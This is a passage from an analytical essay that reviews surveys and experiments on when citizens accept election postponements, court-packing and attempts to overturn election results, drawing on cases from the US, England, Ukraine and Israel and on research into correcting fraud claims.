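Malka and Lelkes may have led people towards this answer by first asking whether Trump had won the popular vote in 2016, whether millions of illegal immigrants had voted, and how often voter fraud occurs. Of the Republicans, 68% said that millions of illegal immigrants had voted, and 73% said that fraud happened somewhat or very often. They might then have felt inconsistent opposing a pause to fix the problem. The question about postponement also implied that ineligible people were voting and that the delay would end once this stopped. No comparison group skipped the questions about fraud, so there is no way to tell how much those questions added to the 52%.

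The 52% is therefore probably too high as an estimate of what Republicans thought in an ordinary week in 2017. It is more useful as a guide to what a campaign might achieve, because a president who wanted to delay an election over fraud would also start by talking about fraud. But other people would argue against him, and these respondents heard no counterarguments.

Republicans who believed the claims about fraud were more likely to support a delay. That doesn't show the belief caused the support, because loyalty to Trump could have produced both, and support was more common among people who identified strongly with the party. In *To vote or not to vote*, Craig and Gainous (2024) tested the causal claim in a national online experiment before the 2020 election. They examined the effects of a false message that voter fraud is common and an opposing message that fraud is rare and that more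 postal voting would be unlikely to increase it much. People who received the false message were more likely to support a hypothetical proposal to postpone the presidential election. The effect depended on respondents' party and political knowledge.

This is the most direct evidence that a false claim can make people more willing to accept a delay. In Graham and Svolik's model, such a claim can have this effect without lowering the democracy weight, δ, because a delay that seems necessary for an honest election looks like less serious misconduct. A person could even support the delay out of concern for democracy. After an election, incumbents can use the same claims to justify rejecting the result.

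Craig and Gainous say that Trump suggested postponing the election "until the country can make sure that only eligible American citizens can vote", but those words match Malka and Lelkes's survey question from 2017. Trump's own post, on 30 July 2020, suggested a delay until people could vote "properly, securely and safely", according to FactCheck.org's *The President's Trumped-Up Claims of Voter Fraud* (2020). During a pandemic, many people would have taken "safely" to refer to health, so his post combined the two reasons for delay that researchers had tested separately.

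### What changed when the delay became a real prospect

In spring 2020, Americans' support for delaying elections fell within a month. Pepinsky (2020), in *Americans Have Become Much Less Supportive of Delaying Elections since March 2020*, reported on surveys he ran with Shana Gadarian and Sara Goodman, which asked people whether they agreed that elections should be delayed "if it means protecting people". The most common answer changed from "strongly agree" in late March to "strongly disagree" by late April. Support fell substantially in every group they looked at, including people who opposed postal voting and people who followed right-wing news.

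Between the two surveys, Wisconsin went ahead with a bitterly contested election during the outbreak. Pepinsky points out that this made the health risks of voting very plain, which might have been expected to make a delay more popular. Perhaps people also noticed that an election could still be held, or concluded that officials should make voting safer and keep the date, but the surveys don't settle this.

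Opposition continued to grow. Pepinsky's *Most Americans Don't Want to Delay Elections in November* reports that by mid-August, in the fourth round of the survey, 63% of Americans strongly opposed delaying elections and another 9% somewhat opposed it. But the two parties had moved apart for the first time. Democrats had become still more opposed, while Republicans had levelled off at about 2 on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly support).

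The gap appeared within weeks of Trump's post, which may have helped cause it. If so, its effect on his supporters was limited. Their opposition stopped growing, but on average they still opposed a delay. Their answers don't contradict the 52% from 2017, because Pepinsky and his colleagues didn't ask about Trump or fraud.

From the third round onwards, the researchers also varied the reason for delaying elections. Some respondents read that elections should be delayed if it meant protecting people, and others that they should be delayed "because a crisis is not a time for politics". The second reason attracted more support in both parties, which is a little surprising because it names no danger that a delay would prevent. Perhaps people no longer thought a delay was necessary for their protection, whereas a general appeal to put politics aside is harder to check. Given this result, the new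 wording should have raised support, so it doesn't explain the fall in support.

Malka and Lelkes had warned in 2017 that their question was hypothetical. If Trump seriously proposed a delay, they wrote, a torrent of opposition would follow, most likely from prominent Republicans too, and citizens would form their opinions in the middle of it. In 2020 Trump only floated the idea, but members of his own party still criticized him. The Republican senator Chuck Grassley replied that the country would follow the law. Lawyers explained that only Congress could move the date, and Jerry Goldfeder, who teaches election law at Fordham University, called the chance of a divided Congress doing so "beyond remote."

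A survey question about a hypothetical postponement leaves out most of what people would hear about a real one. Respondents are given one reason for a delay and none against it, and their answer has no consequences for them. They may imagine a short delay under a president they trust. When a real delay is proposed, people learn who would stay in office and for how long, and they hear from opponents, judges and sometimes protesters, as they did in Senegal in 2024. Resistance can also stop a postponement before anyone formally proposes it. Plutowski and Zechmeister mention that Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, reportedly raised the idea of postponing city elections after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and backed down when he met resistance.

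Malka and Lelkes also noted that the publicity could instead increase support for a delay. In a heated national argument, people who dislike the idea might come to accept it because the other party opposes it. The partisan gap of August 2020 is weak evidence of this, and a president who pressed the proposal for months might have widened the gap.

The government considered postponing some local elections in England in 2026. It asked 63 areas whether a delay would free up staff and resources for reorganising local councils, according to *Response to claims on local elections postponement* (2026), a post by MHCLG, the ministry responsible. Ministers then announced delays in 30 of them. GB News reported that a JL Partners poll found 82% of voters in affected areas wanted the elections to go ahead and 5% supported the delays. After hearing the government's reason, only 17% found it acceptable.

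Those figures are far from the 59.2% in Latin America. The reason for the postponement was administrative convenience, not an emergency, and voters were about to lose an election already scheduled. Some may also have been looking forward to voting against Labour, the governing party. James Johnson, a co-founder of JL Partners, spoke of "election cancellations", and if his interviewers used similar language, it could have hardened people's answers. Public anger didn't necessarily stop the plan, which ministers withdrew on 16 February because of legal advice, according to the Institute for Government's *Local elections 2026* (2026).

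The plan was also not clearly undemocratic. The Institute for Government (2026), a think tank, saw some logic in not electing people to councils that were about to disappear. But it said ministers should delay a vote only after making a final decision on how to reorganise the area and when its elections will take place, which they had not done in 2026. Such a rule would help voters judge a delay without guessing at anyone's motives.

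In the United States, Trump raised the subject again in January 2026, saying of the midterms that "we shouldn't even have an election". In a YouGov (2026) poll of 8,002 adults, 14% approved of the remark and 64% disapproved. A month later, States United found very little support for letting him cancel the midterms by executive order. Even among Republicans, 13% agreed that he should be able to and 59% disagreed (Beihl, 2026, *Half of Americans Are Concerned President Trump May Use the Military*).

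The 13% and the 52% of 2017 come from different questions, so the drop is weak evidence that Republicans have become much more attached to elections. The 2017 question described a temporary delay with a purpose and followed a series of questions about fraud, while the 2026 question was about outright cancellation and gave no reason for it. Any of these differences could account for much of the drop. The 28% of Republicans who took neither side in 2026 might be more responsive than the others if someone offered them a reason.

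### Ukraine's wartime elections question

Ukraine last held national elections in 2019. Its law does not allow them under martial law, which the government declared when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022. The delay therefore has a recognised legal basis, and nobody in the country needs a campaign to believe the reason for it. Accepting the delay is not tolerance of an undemocratic act, so long as the war actually prevents the vote and isn't just the government's excuse.

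Most Ukrainians accept the postponement of their presidential election. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology interviewed 1,002 people in September 2026 and found that 71% opposed holding the election during the war (Doluda, 2026, *More than half of Ukrainians say Zelensky should not run for president*). In the same survey, 53% said that President Volodymyr Zelensky should not run for a second term. At least 24% of respondents must have held both views, and loyalty to Zelensky can't explain their opposition to a wartime election.

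Support for the delay has also held up while support for Zelensky has fallen. In December 2023, 59% of Ukrainians wanted him to run again, and by September 2026 only 42% did. Over part of that period, KIIS asked people to choose between elections before a ceasefire, after a ceasefire with security guarantees, or only after a final peace agreement. *Only 10% of Ukrainians believe elections are possible before ceasefire* (Pohorilov, 2026) reported that in December 2025, 10% chose the first option, 23% the second and 59% the third. The share choosing the third rose to 69% in March 2026, according to UNN's *Almost 70% of Ukrainians oppose elections until the end of the war* (2026). By early August it had dropped back to 57%, according to Dengi.ua's *Trust in Zelenskyy Has Declined, but Ukrainians Do Not Support Elections* (2026). The 71% from September comes from a different question and can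 include people who would be content with a vote after a ceasefire, so it isn't a new rise.

Support for postponing elections still varies with trust in Zelensky. In December, only 3% to 4% of those who trusted him wanted elections before the fighting ended, compared with 28% of those who completely distrusted him. According to 24 Канал's *Выборы и второй срок Зеленского* (2026), 53% of those who completely distrusted him in September wanted elections immediately, while 58% of those who somewhat distrusted him opposed this. Even when an invasion is the reason for the delay, the president's strongest critics are the most likely to reject a postponement that keeps him in office. Ukraine seems unusual in how many of his milder critics accept it.

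In August 2026, the former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, argued the other side and called for a wartime election. Schneid's *Zelenskyy Faces Pressure to Hold Elections. What Stands in the Way?* (2026) described this as a direct challenge to the president. *Zelensky rejects wartime elections, says would 'split' Ukraine* (The New Indian Express, 2026) records Zelensky's answer that a wartime election would be too dangerous and would divide the country. Fedorov was popular enough that his dismissal had set off protests across Ukraine. But Doluda reports that the public did not respond well to his proposal, because soldiers, people near the front and millions of Ukrainians abroad would have had trouble voting. People could observe these problems for themselves.

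KIIS interviews people only in government-controlled territory, so its surveys miss people under occupation and refugees, of whom 4.43 million had temporary protection in the European Union in August 2026. Some of these people might be more impatient for a vote than those surveyed, or more worried about being left out of one. KIIS also warns that the war adds errors beyond the usual sampling margin.

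It is harder to tell when the reason for postponing an election has ended. Zelensky has offered to organise elections once Russia agrees to a 60-day ceasefire. Ukraine's election commission wants a gap of six months or more after martial law ends before an election gets under way. *Ukraine's next election* (Schäffer, 2026) argues that a ceasefire would let preparations begin but would not by itself make a fair election feasible. That may be right, but an incumbent who wanted to stay in office could make the same argument long after the fighting had stopped. Voters can see whether a war is still going on much more easily than they can judge whether an electoral register is ready. The share of Ukrainians who favoured a vote after a ceasefire with security guarantees rose from 13% in March 2026 to 23% in August (Первак, *КМІС*). If a ceasefire came and the government then let the preparations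 stall, these people would probably be among the first to object.

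## When citizens accept court-packing

Court-packing is harder to notice than a cancelled election because the enlarged court goes on hearing cases much as before. Any harm comes later, when the court allows something it would once have stopped. The change may also be lawful. Governments in Hungary and El Salvador gained control of their highest courts through parliaments they dominated. Supporters may sincerely see the change as a repair, as the judges of Poland's Constitutional Tribunal saw the change to their court. *Accountability for Court Packing* (Nelson and Driscoll, 2023) lists five American states whose legislatures seriously considered packing their courts over about fifteen years, and in some cases did so. Many of these proposals drew little public outcry.

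### Is enlarging a court undemocratic?

Braver argues in *Court-Packing* that Congress has changed the Supreme Court's size seven times, but almost never mainly to alter the Court's ideological balance. He worries most about retaliation. If one party adds four seats, the next majority can add six, and eventually nobody has much reason to respect the Court's decisions. Judges also tend to outlast the governments that appoint them, so a party that packs a court can keep some control over policy after voters remove it from office.

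Advocates of a larger Supreme Court reply that politicians have already manipulated it. In 2016, Senate Republicans refused to consider Barack Obama's nominee because an election was coming, and in 2020 they confirmed Donald Trump's nominee about a week before one. Demand Justice, an advocacy group that Nelson and Driscoll quote, called these seats stolen and wanted Congress to add new ones to "restore balance". An older argument, based on majority rule, is that unelected justices who serve for life can block laws that voters have supported at several elections in a row.

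The complaint about 2016 and 2020 may well justify some remedy, but that doesn't mean the party making it should fill all the new seats. A law that took effect only after the next election, or that both parties supported, would be easier to accept as a remedy. Few voters will read a court bill closely enough to find such details, so most will have to rely on the reason politicians give and on which politicians give it.

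### Roosevelt takes his case to the radio

In November 1936, Franklin D. Roosevelt won re-election by a landslide. The Supreme Court had struck down several laws from the New Deal, his programme for recovering from the Depression, and on 5 February 1937 he proposed to enlarge the Court. He would appoint up to six extra justices, one for each justice over 70 who did not retire.

Roosevelt first presented the plan as help for elderly judges who could not keep up with their work. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes answered that the Court had no backlog. The argument about age was also weak because Louis Brandeis, the oldest justice at 80, had often voted to uphold New Deal laws, as the Bill of Rights Institute's *Court Packing and Constitutional Revolution* points out. In a radio address on 9 March, Roosevelt changed his argument and described a struggle between popular government and unelected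 judges, but he still named faster and cheaper justice as the plan's first goal.

Gallup polled national samples about the plan 18 times between February and June, so this is one of the earliest campaigns with a good record of public opinion. In early March, 47% favoured the plan and 53% opposed it, according to Gallup's *A Supreme Court Power Play*. About 70% of Democrats were in favour and 92% of Republicans were against. A president who had just won a landslide had therefore failed to persuade about three in ten of his own party's supporters. Other polls from the late 1930s indicate that voters' policy views were more moderate than the landslide suggested, which may be one reason.

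Those two figures add up to 100%, so they seem to leave out people with no opinion. With those people included, support averaged about 39% from February to May and opposition about 46%. Opposition fell from a high of 49% on 3 March, the day before Roosevelt began promoting the plan in a speech to Democrats, to a low of 41% on 24 March, two weeks after the radio address. The campaign may have reduced opposition by as much as 8 percentage points, though comparing the highest poll with the lowest probably exaggerates the change.

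The gain did not last. On 29 March, the Court upheld a minimum-wage law from Washington State. In April it upheld the Wagner Act, which gave the federal government wide powers over labour relations, and in May it upheld Social Security. Roosevelt was now asking for new justices to protect laws that the existing justices were upholding. Support in the polls fell quickly, but opposition didn't return to its early-March level, so some former supporters had apparently become unsure rather than hostile. This suggests a milder change than the one described in a history of the Court and public opinion, in which Friedman writes that the public turned squarely against the plan at this point.

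The justices had voted on the minimum-wage case before Roosevelt's radio address and announced the decision after it, according to Teaching American History's *Fireside Chat on the Reorganization of the Judiciary*. The public did not know about the earlier vote and could respond only to the announcement. Many people at the time thought Roosevelt had frightened the justices into changing sides.

On 18 May, Justice Willis Van Devanter, a reliable opponent of the New Deal, said he would retire. This gave Roosevelt his first chance to appoint a justice. Van Devanter chose the date deliberately, after two senators told him that retiring on the day of the Senate Judiciary Committee's vote would help defeat the bill, as Carson and Kleinerman (2002) recount in *A switch in time saves nine*. The committee voted against the bill that day, 10 to 8.

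Caldeira (1987), in *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, analysed the 18 polls and concluded that the justices' behaviour and the mass media had a crucial influence on opinion. He wrote that the Court had left Roosevelt "arguing for a radical reform on the slimmest of justifications". The order of events fits this conclusion, since opposition fell around the time of the radio address and support fell as the Court began approving New Deal laws. The effect of Van Devanter's retirement is harder to isolate because support was already falling when he announced it. The retirement may have mattered more to senators looking for a reason to vote no.

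Roosevelt's opponents campaigned too. A committee led by the newspaper publisher Frank Gannett sent more than 15 million letters against the plan, with mailings aimed at farmers, lawyers, doctors and clergy. Mail let the opponents reach particular groups, whereas Roosevelt used the newer medium of radio to give everyone the same speech. Republicans in Congress mostly kept quiet, which made it harder for Roosevelt to turn the dispute into a test of party loyalty.

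In July, the Senate sent the bill back to committee by 70 votes to 20. Public opinion was not the only cause. Braga (2019) describes one theory that Democrats in Congress lost interest once the Court stopped blocking the New Deal, and another that the bill failed because Roosevelt refused to compromise. Carson and Kleinerman argue that the plan nonetheless achieved its purpose, because Roosevelt wanted different rulings and got them. Their argument is weaker if the justices had already made up their minds. Even so, an incumbent can lose the public argument about a court and still get favourable decisions from it.

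### The same plan with different reasons

The Gallup polls can't show whether Roosevelt's change of argument mattered, because so much else was happening. Nelson and Driscoll tested whether the stated reason for court-packing matters in three survey experiments in 2018 and 2019. Respondents read about a US senator who was seeking re-election and wanted to enlarge the lower federal courts. In the first experiment, the plan would add 64 appeals judges and 189 trial judges, increases of 37% and nearly 30%. The researchers randomly varied the senator's party and the reason for the plan. Some respondents read that legal experts from both parties agreed it would help courts manage a backlog, and others read that the experts agreed it was "an ideological attempt to stack the federal judiciary with like-minded judges".

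The researchers measured support for the senator by combining three answers: whether respondents would vote for him, what they thought of his performance, and whether they supported the plan. Respondents who read about stacking the courts were less supportive by half a standard deviation, a moderate difference. Support also depended heavily on the senator's party. On a scale from 0 to 1, a senator from the respondent's own party who wanted to reduce a backlog scored more than half a point higher than a senator from the other party who wanted to stack the courts.

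Nelson and Driscoll expected people to be less bothered by open stacking when their own party did it, or even to reward it. They found no evidence of either in any experiment. Partisans were more favorable to their own party's senator whichever reason they read, but they still preferred the backlog as a reason over stacking. This is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that a politician who openly admits to packing a court loses some support even among supporters.

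The experts in the first experiment made the reason more believable than it would be in an ordinary campaign, where the other party would dispute it. In the 2019 experiment, the senator gave the reason himself, and citing efficiency still did better than promising "qualified, conservative judges" or their liberal equivalent. About 49% of the 1,500 respondents approved of the plan and 53% approved of the senator's performance, but only 26% said they would vote for him.

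According to Nelson and Driscoll, an experiment by the political scientists Albertus and Grossman in the United States, Argentina, Mexico and Brazil also found more support for court-packing when the respondent's own party proposed it, but the stated justification made no difference. Albertus and Grossman measured support for the proposal instead of the politician. That probably doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about justifications, because Nelson and Driscoll say that all three of their questions, including the one about the proposal, gave similar results. The effect of a good reason may depend on how believable it is and how bluntly the alternative describes the plan.

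Respondents who saw the federal courts as more legitimate gave less support to a senator from the other party who wanted to pack them, but their view of the courts made no detectable difference when the senator came from their own party. Nelson and Driscoll conclude that politicians can pack courts "with relative impunity" among their own supporters.

The experiments can't establish that conclusion, because every respondent read about a senator who wanted more judges and none read about one who left the courts alone. People would have liked their own party's senator better whatever he proposed, so we can't tell from his higher score how much support he lost by proposing the plan.

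### What politicians lose by attacking a court

*The Costs of Court Curbing* (Driscoll and Nelson, 2023), a different study by the same two political scientists, includes the missing comparison. In August 2021, they asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans about a senator. Some read that he supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on controversial issues such as abortion and school prayer. Others read that he opposed the plan, or merely that he had honoured the Court's role in American government.

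This was court-curbing, which reduces a court's powers, whereas court-packing leaves those powers intact and changes who uses them. Partisans could respond differently to the two, because friendly judges with full powers are more useful to a party than a court that can't rule on abortion at all.

When respondents didn't know the senator's party, their support for him was 0.14 points lower on a 0 to 1 scale if he backed the plan than if he opposed it. Senators from the respondent's own party also lost support, and the loss was not clearly smaller than for senators from the other party. But a senator from the respondent's own party who attacked the Court still scored 0.42, compared with 0.19 for one from the other party who did the same.

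Respondents also divided an imaginary $1,000 among the senator, his opponent and a different Senate race. When their own party's senator supported the plan, they gave him $104 less than if he had opposed it. They gave only $29 of that to his opponent, who could unseat him, and the other $75 to the different race.

Most of the punishment came from the third of respondents who regarded the Court as most legitimate. Among the other two-thirds, Driscoll and Nelson found no evidence that the senator fared worse for attacking the Court than for defending it. People who respected the Court most also cut their donations to their own party's senator by 45%, which fits poorly with the finding that such people are lenient toward their own party over court-packing. *Are Courts Different?* (2023) adds to this disagreement with an experiment in which Americans disliked a plan to take powers from a court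 more than a similar plan aimed at a government agency, but the extra dislike faded when their own party was responsible.

Partisans probably do mind when their own side attacks a court, but not enough to help the other side win. It is still unclear whether they mind packing less than curbing, and an experiment that tested both plans on similar respondents would help answer that.

### Israel's government loses the argument

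In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's new government proposed to give the ruling coalition control over the selection of judges, and to let a bare majority in parliament override Supreme Court rulings that struck down laws. Supporters made a reasonable-sounding case that the Court had taken on powers no voter had given it, and that elected politicians should have more say over who sits there. The coalition had a majority in parliament, so it didn't need opposition votes.

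It still failed to win over the wider public. Polls generally found more opponents than supporters, and hundreds of thousands of people joined protests that lasted months. Some army reservists said they would stop volunteering for duty. In late March, Netanyahu dismissed his defence minister, Yoav Gallant, for urging a halt to the legislation. Crowds filled the streets that night, unions called a general strike the next day, and Netanyahu suspended the plan.

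In July, parliament still passed a smaller part of the plan, which stopped courts from overruling government decisions for being unreasonable, but the Supreme Court struck it down 8 to 7 in January 2024. In March 2025, while the public was mostly focused on a war, parliament passed a law giving politicians more influence over judicial appointments after the next election.

Israel differs from the experiments in ways that probably strengthened the resistance. The government announced several changes at once and was open about wanting to weaken the Court, so people could easily see what was at stake. Israel also has no single-document constitution and only one chamber of parliament, which leaves the Supreme Court as one of the few checks on a governing majority. Opponents did far more than disapprove. They went on strike and refused to serve, causing disruption that surveys don't measure. The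 law of 2025 suggests that an incumbent can also wait until people tire of an argument or have more serious worries.

### Party, rulings, legality and argument

A candidate's party has the largest effect on voters' choices in the experiments. In their second study, Driscoll and Nelson ran a candidate-choice experiment with 1,000 people recruited online, varying the candidates' party, policies and position on limiting the Supreme Court. In contests between a Democrat and a Republican, respondents were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose a candidate from their own party. Supporting background checks for gun buyers or protecting LGBT people from discrimination raised a candidate's chances by 13 to 15 points. Supporting a plan to curb the Court lowered them by only about 4 points, close to the 3.5 points that Graham and Svolik found for undemocratic positions in realistic contests.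 When both candidates came from the respondent's own party, the reduction was 6 points.

These numbers measure party loyalty more directly than they measure the hope of gaining from the party's judges. Respondents may support their own party's court plan because they want friendly rulings or because they trust the people proposing it, and Nelson and Driscoll say their results fit both explanations. The difference matters to a campaign because people who trust the party may need no argument, while people who want friendly rulings have to believe the new judges will deliver them.

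In 1937, the Court's rulings seem to have changed public opinion more lastingly than Roosevelt's speeches did, though only one historical case supports this. Researchers still disagree about whether people see a court as less legitimate when they dislike its decisions. *Policy Disagreement and Judicial Legitimacy* (Badas 2019) uses Roosevelt's plan to examine this question. Rulings can also affect how people see an incumbent. In Grossmann's interview *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?*, Driscoll, Nelson and Jay Krehbiel report that Americans respond well to courts that strike down executive actions, with little sign that partisanship interferes. If so, packing a court also helps an incumbent by preventing rulings that might have shown the public he had broken the law.

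Legality appears to matter less, although none of these experiments varied it. *Public Response to Proposals to Reform the Supreme Court*, an earlier survey, found that 60% of Americans favoured replacing the justices' life tenure with fixed terms, more than double the share who favoured enlarging the Court. Support for enlargement was about 20 percentage points below support for Roosevelt's plan. Fixed terms might require a constitutional amendment, while Congress could enlarge the Court with an ordinary law. People preferred the change that was legally harder to make, perhaps because it would apply to both parties' justices.

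Arguments for court-packing can make a real difference when the reason given is believable. The senator in the experiments could truthfully say that lower federal courts have too many cases. The Supreme Court now decides far fewer cases a year than it did decades ago, so a president who wanted to enlarge it would have trouble blaming its workload, which was Roosevelt's argument. Nelson and Driscoll think the effects they found are close to the maximum, because each respondent read one reason and heard nobody dispute it. Roosevelt, by contrast, faced a chief justice who could correct him and 15 million letters against his plan.

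## When citizens accept overturning an election result

To overturn a lost election, an incumbent usually has to convince supporters that the published result is false. Supporters can defend enlarging a court as good for the country, but hardly anyone argues in public that the loser of an election should take office, so they argue that the loser really won. A person who ends up backing a reversal may therefore hear a claim of fraud, believe it, lose confidence in the count, and then support a remedy such as a hand recount, a new election, or having the legislature set the votes aside.

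Experiments give good evidence that a politician's fraud claims lower confidence in elections among that politician's own supporters. There is much less evidence on whether losing confidence leads people to support an undemocratic remedy. Someone who badly wants their side to stay in power may also favour overturning the result first and adopt the fraud claim afterwards.

### What a fraud claim does to confidence

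Clayton, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Elite rhetoric can undermine democratic norms*, tested the effect of Donald Trump's attacks on the 2020 election in the month before the vote. They recruited about 2,150 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. In each of two surveys a few days apart, respondents read 20 real tweets by Trump. Everyone saw the same ten ordinary tweets. For the other ten, the researchers randomly assigned each person to read more ordinary tweets, attacks on the legitimacy of the election, or tweets that broke other presidential norms.

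The attacks on the election lowered trust in elections by 0.24 standard deviations among people who approved of Trump's performance and raised it by 0.11 among people who disapproved. Approvers also became more likely to believe that elections were rigged. Because approvers made up 31.6% of the sample, the two changes in trust nearly cancelled out (0.316 × (−0.24) + 0.684 × 0.11 ≈ 0). The sample average therefore obscures the effect on approvers, the people an incumbent most needs.

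A change of 0.24 standard deviations is modest. If approvers' trust followed a bell curve, a change that size would move about 9 or 10 in every 100 of them from above the old midpoint to below it. But these people had already heard months of similar claims, so the experiment measured only the effect of 20 more tweets.

Clayton and colleagues found no measurable change in support for political violence or for democracy. Their democracy questions asked whether it would be good for the country to have army rule, a democratic system, or a strong leader who ignores Congress and elections. In the full sample, respondents were also about as likely as before to agree that accepting election losses peacefully is an important part of democracy. These results are less reassuring than they sound, because a voter can want to overturn an election without any change in their democracy weight, δ. A person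 who thinks that Joe Biden's votes were fake can sincerely agree that losers should accept defeat and still want Trump to stay, because they think Trump did not lose.

An experiment after the 2018 midterms gave similar results. Berlinski, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *The Effects of Unsubstantiated Claims of Voter Fraud on Confidence in Elections*, showed tweets to 4,283 Americans in December 2018 and January 2019. Prominent Republicans, including Trump and Senators Lindsey Graham and Marco Rubio, had made baseless claims of fraud in November 2018 while officials were still counting votes. Such claims were much rarer then than in 2020, so fewer respondents would have been used to them.

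Reading four of these tweets lowered confidence in elections by 0.147 standard deviations, compared with reading non-political tweets. Reading eight lowered it by 0.168, not measurably more. The effects appeared mainly among Republicans and people who approved of Trump. Answers to five questions about support for democracy did not change. The small difference between four tweets and eight suggests that repeating a claim in one sitting adds little, although hearing it every week for a year could work differently.

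Neither experiment can separate believing a claim from losing confidence in the count. One respondent might believe a story about fake ballots and so trust the result less. Another might not care about the details but notice that Trump is angry about the election and rate everything about it lower. Both would give similar answers, but only the first is likely to respond to evidence about ballots.

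Larger changes occurred outside the experiments. *Prebunking and Credible Source Corrections Increase Election Credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues) cites surveys in which the share of Trump's supporters who were confident in the national count fell from 56% to 28% after the 2020 election, while the share among his opponents rose from 61% to 88%. Some of this happens after any election, because people trust the process more when their side wins. Trump had also often claimed fraud before the 2016 election, but studies reviewed by Berlinski and colleagues found that his voters' confidence did not measurably change during that campaign and rose after he won. Fraud claims may do the most damage when supporters are also trying to explain a defeat.

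### Did the claims weaken support for democracy itself?

Justwan and Williamson found wider damage in *Trump and Trust* (2022). They surveyed 991 people on Mechanical Turk on 7 November 2020, four days after the election. Half read a slightly shortened version of a real Fox News story from that August, in which Trump accused the Democrats of using postal voting to steal the election. For comparison, the other half read a story about a mysterious stone slab.

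People who read Trump's accusation were less likely to think that elections make the government pay a great deal of attention to what people think (40.6%, compared with 49.6%). They were also less likely to disagree that public officials don't care much about people like them (23.5%, compared with 29.2%). Agreement that democracy is better than any other form of government fell from 89.9% to 85.7%. Agreement that their own vote had been counted fairly did not clearly change overall, but it fell from 88.4% to 80.0% among Republicans.

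| Experiment | Dates | Respondents | What the comparison group read | Support for democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlinski and colleagues | December 2018 to January 2019 | 4,283 | Non-political tweets | No measurable change |
| Clayton and colleagues | October 2020 | 2,151 | Trump's ordinary tweets | No measurable change |
| Justwan and Williamson | 7 November 2020 | 991 | A story about a stone slab | Fell by 4.2 percentage points |

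Sample size probably doesn't explain the disagreement. A fall from 89.9% to 85.7% converts to roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Clayton and colleagues estimated their effect on support for democracy to within about 0.06 standard deviations either way, so they would have detected a change that large. The mix of respondents isn't an obvious explanation either. Both teams used Mechanical Turk, where liberals are overrepresented, and Justwan and Williamson found that support for democracy fell by similar amounts whatever the respondent's party.

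The questions differed more. Justwan and Williamson used a single statement, that democracy may have problems but is better than any other form of government. People who have just read that an election is being stolen might agree less firmly because their own democracy seems to be in poor shape, even if they don't want the army to take over. A question about army rule would not measure that disappointment.

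Timing may also matter. Clayton and colleagues finished their surveys ten days before the vote, when claims of fraud were still predictions. Berlinski and colleagues ran theirs weeks after an election that had left the president in office. Justwan and Williamson surveyed people on the day that news organisations declared Biden the winner, while Trump was refusing to concede.

Justwan and Williamson's comparison group could also have made the effect look larger. That group read about a stone slab and had no reminder of the election. In Clayton and colleagues' experiment, everyone read tweets by Trump, so any general reaction to him would have cancelled out. This matters because support for democracy also fell among Democrats, who were unlikely to believe the accusation. Justwan and Williamson suspect that many Democrats saw the accusation itself as a plan to undermine the result. If so, part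 of the fall came from alarm about Trump, which would make people less tolerant of a reversal. The finding that fraud claims weaken support for democracy is still tentative because it rests on one experiment and one question.

### From doubt to a remedy

None of these experiments asked respondents whether officials should set a result aside. An earlier experiment by the political scientists Albertson and Guiler, which Berlinski and colleagues describe, came closer. People who read that experts considered the 2016 election vulnerable to manipulation and fraud became less willing to accept its outcome. However, experts are an unusual source for such a claim, and someone can refuse to accept an outcome without wanting it annulled. Craig and Gainous measured support for an undemocratic remedy, but that remedy was postponing an election rather than overturning a result.

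Goldman and colleagues provide the best evidence about which remedies people support after a real defeat. Among Republicans who had said losers should concede, only about half as many approved of legislators reassigning votes to Trump as approved of lawsuits. Many people who doubted the result evidently had limits on what they would support. But lawsuits can fail, as dozens of Trump's did, and a person who is certain of fraud may take each failure as a sign that the judges are involved too.

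Many Republican politicians did little to stop this process. An anonymous senior official asked at the time, "What is the downside for humoring him for this little bit of time?" According to the official, nobody seriously thought the result would change. Trump then pressed Georgia's chief election official to find him enough votes to win the state. He also asked his vice president, Mike Pence, to reject electoral votes when Congress met to count them on 6 January 2021. Both men refused, and Congress confirmed Biden's victory after police cleared Trump's supporters from the Capitol.

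In 2020, very low confidence among Republicans was not enough to overturn the result, because judges and officials would not cooperate. But public belief still affected what politicians did. More than half of House Republicans voted to reject some of Biden's electoral votes, and it is hard to imagine so many doing this if their voters had trusted the count. In late 2022, 55% of Republicans still said that Biden had won only because of fraud or that they weren't sure he had won fairly. In 2024, voters returned Trump to the presidency. Measured by vote choice, his voters tolerated an attempt to reverse an election, though many of them were thinking about prices or immigration.

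A future attempt to overturn an election result might meet less resistance inside the federal government. *Inside Trump's Effort to "Take Over" the Midterm Elections* (Clark and Fifield, 2026) reported that at least 75 nonpartisan career staff had left the government. The new political appointees included ten people who had helped Trump try to overturn the 2020 result. State officials and judges could still refuse to cooperate, but with fewer obstacles in Washington, more would depend on whether the public objected.

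### What corrections achieved

Berlinski and colleagues also tested whether fact-checks could restore confidence in elections. One group read four tweets alleging fraud, then four from the Associated Press, PBS NewsHour and *The New York Times* explaining that the claims were unfounded. Their confidence in elections was not measurably higher than that of people who read only the tweets alleging fraud.

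Carey and colleagues had more success with two other kinds of correction. In the weeks before the 2022 midterms, they divided 3,772 Americans into three groups. One group read articles about Republican judges and officials who had affirmed that Biden won in 2020. These sources were credible in the sense that they spoke against their own party's interest. A second group read articles that listed rumours they might hear about the coming election and described the security procedures that guard against each kind of fraud. The researchers call this prebunking, because it gives people accurate information before they meet a false claim. The third group read neither kind of article.

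Both corrections immediately raised confidence and reduced belief in fraud. When Carey and colleagues questioned the same people again in later surveys, only prebunking still measurably reduced belief in fraud.

They repeated the experiment in Brazil in February 2023, a few weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, had stormed government buildings. The credible sources were Bolsonaro's own allies and independent election observers. Both corrections worked again, and prebunking worked better. The American findings are less likely to be a fluke given this result in a second country, so soon after an attempt to undo an election by force. In both countries, the corrections often had larger effects on people who had been misinformed beforehand or were more inclined to believe false claims.

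In a third experiment, run in the United States in January 2023, Carey and colleagues removed the warning about false claims from half of the prebunking articles. The articles had a statistically significant effect only without the warning, but the difference between the two versions could have been due to chance. The warning may be harmless, but there is no sign that it helps. The researchers conclude that people learned how officials secure elections. They also suggest that partisans find it easier to dispute a statement about who won than a description of how ballots are handled.

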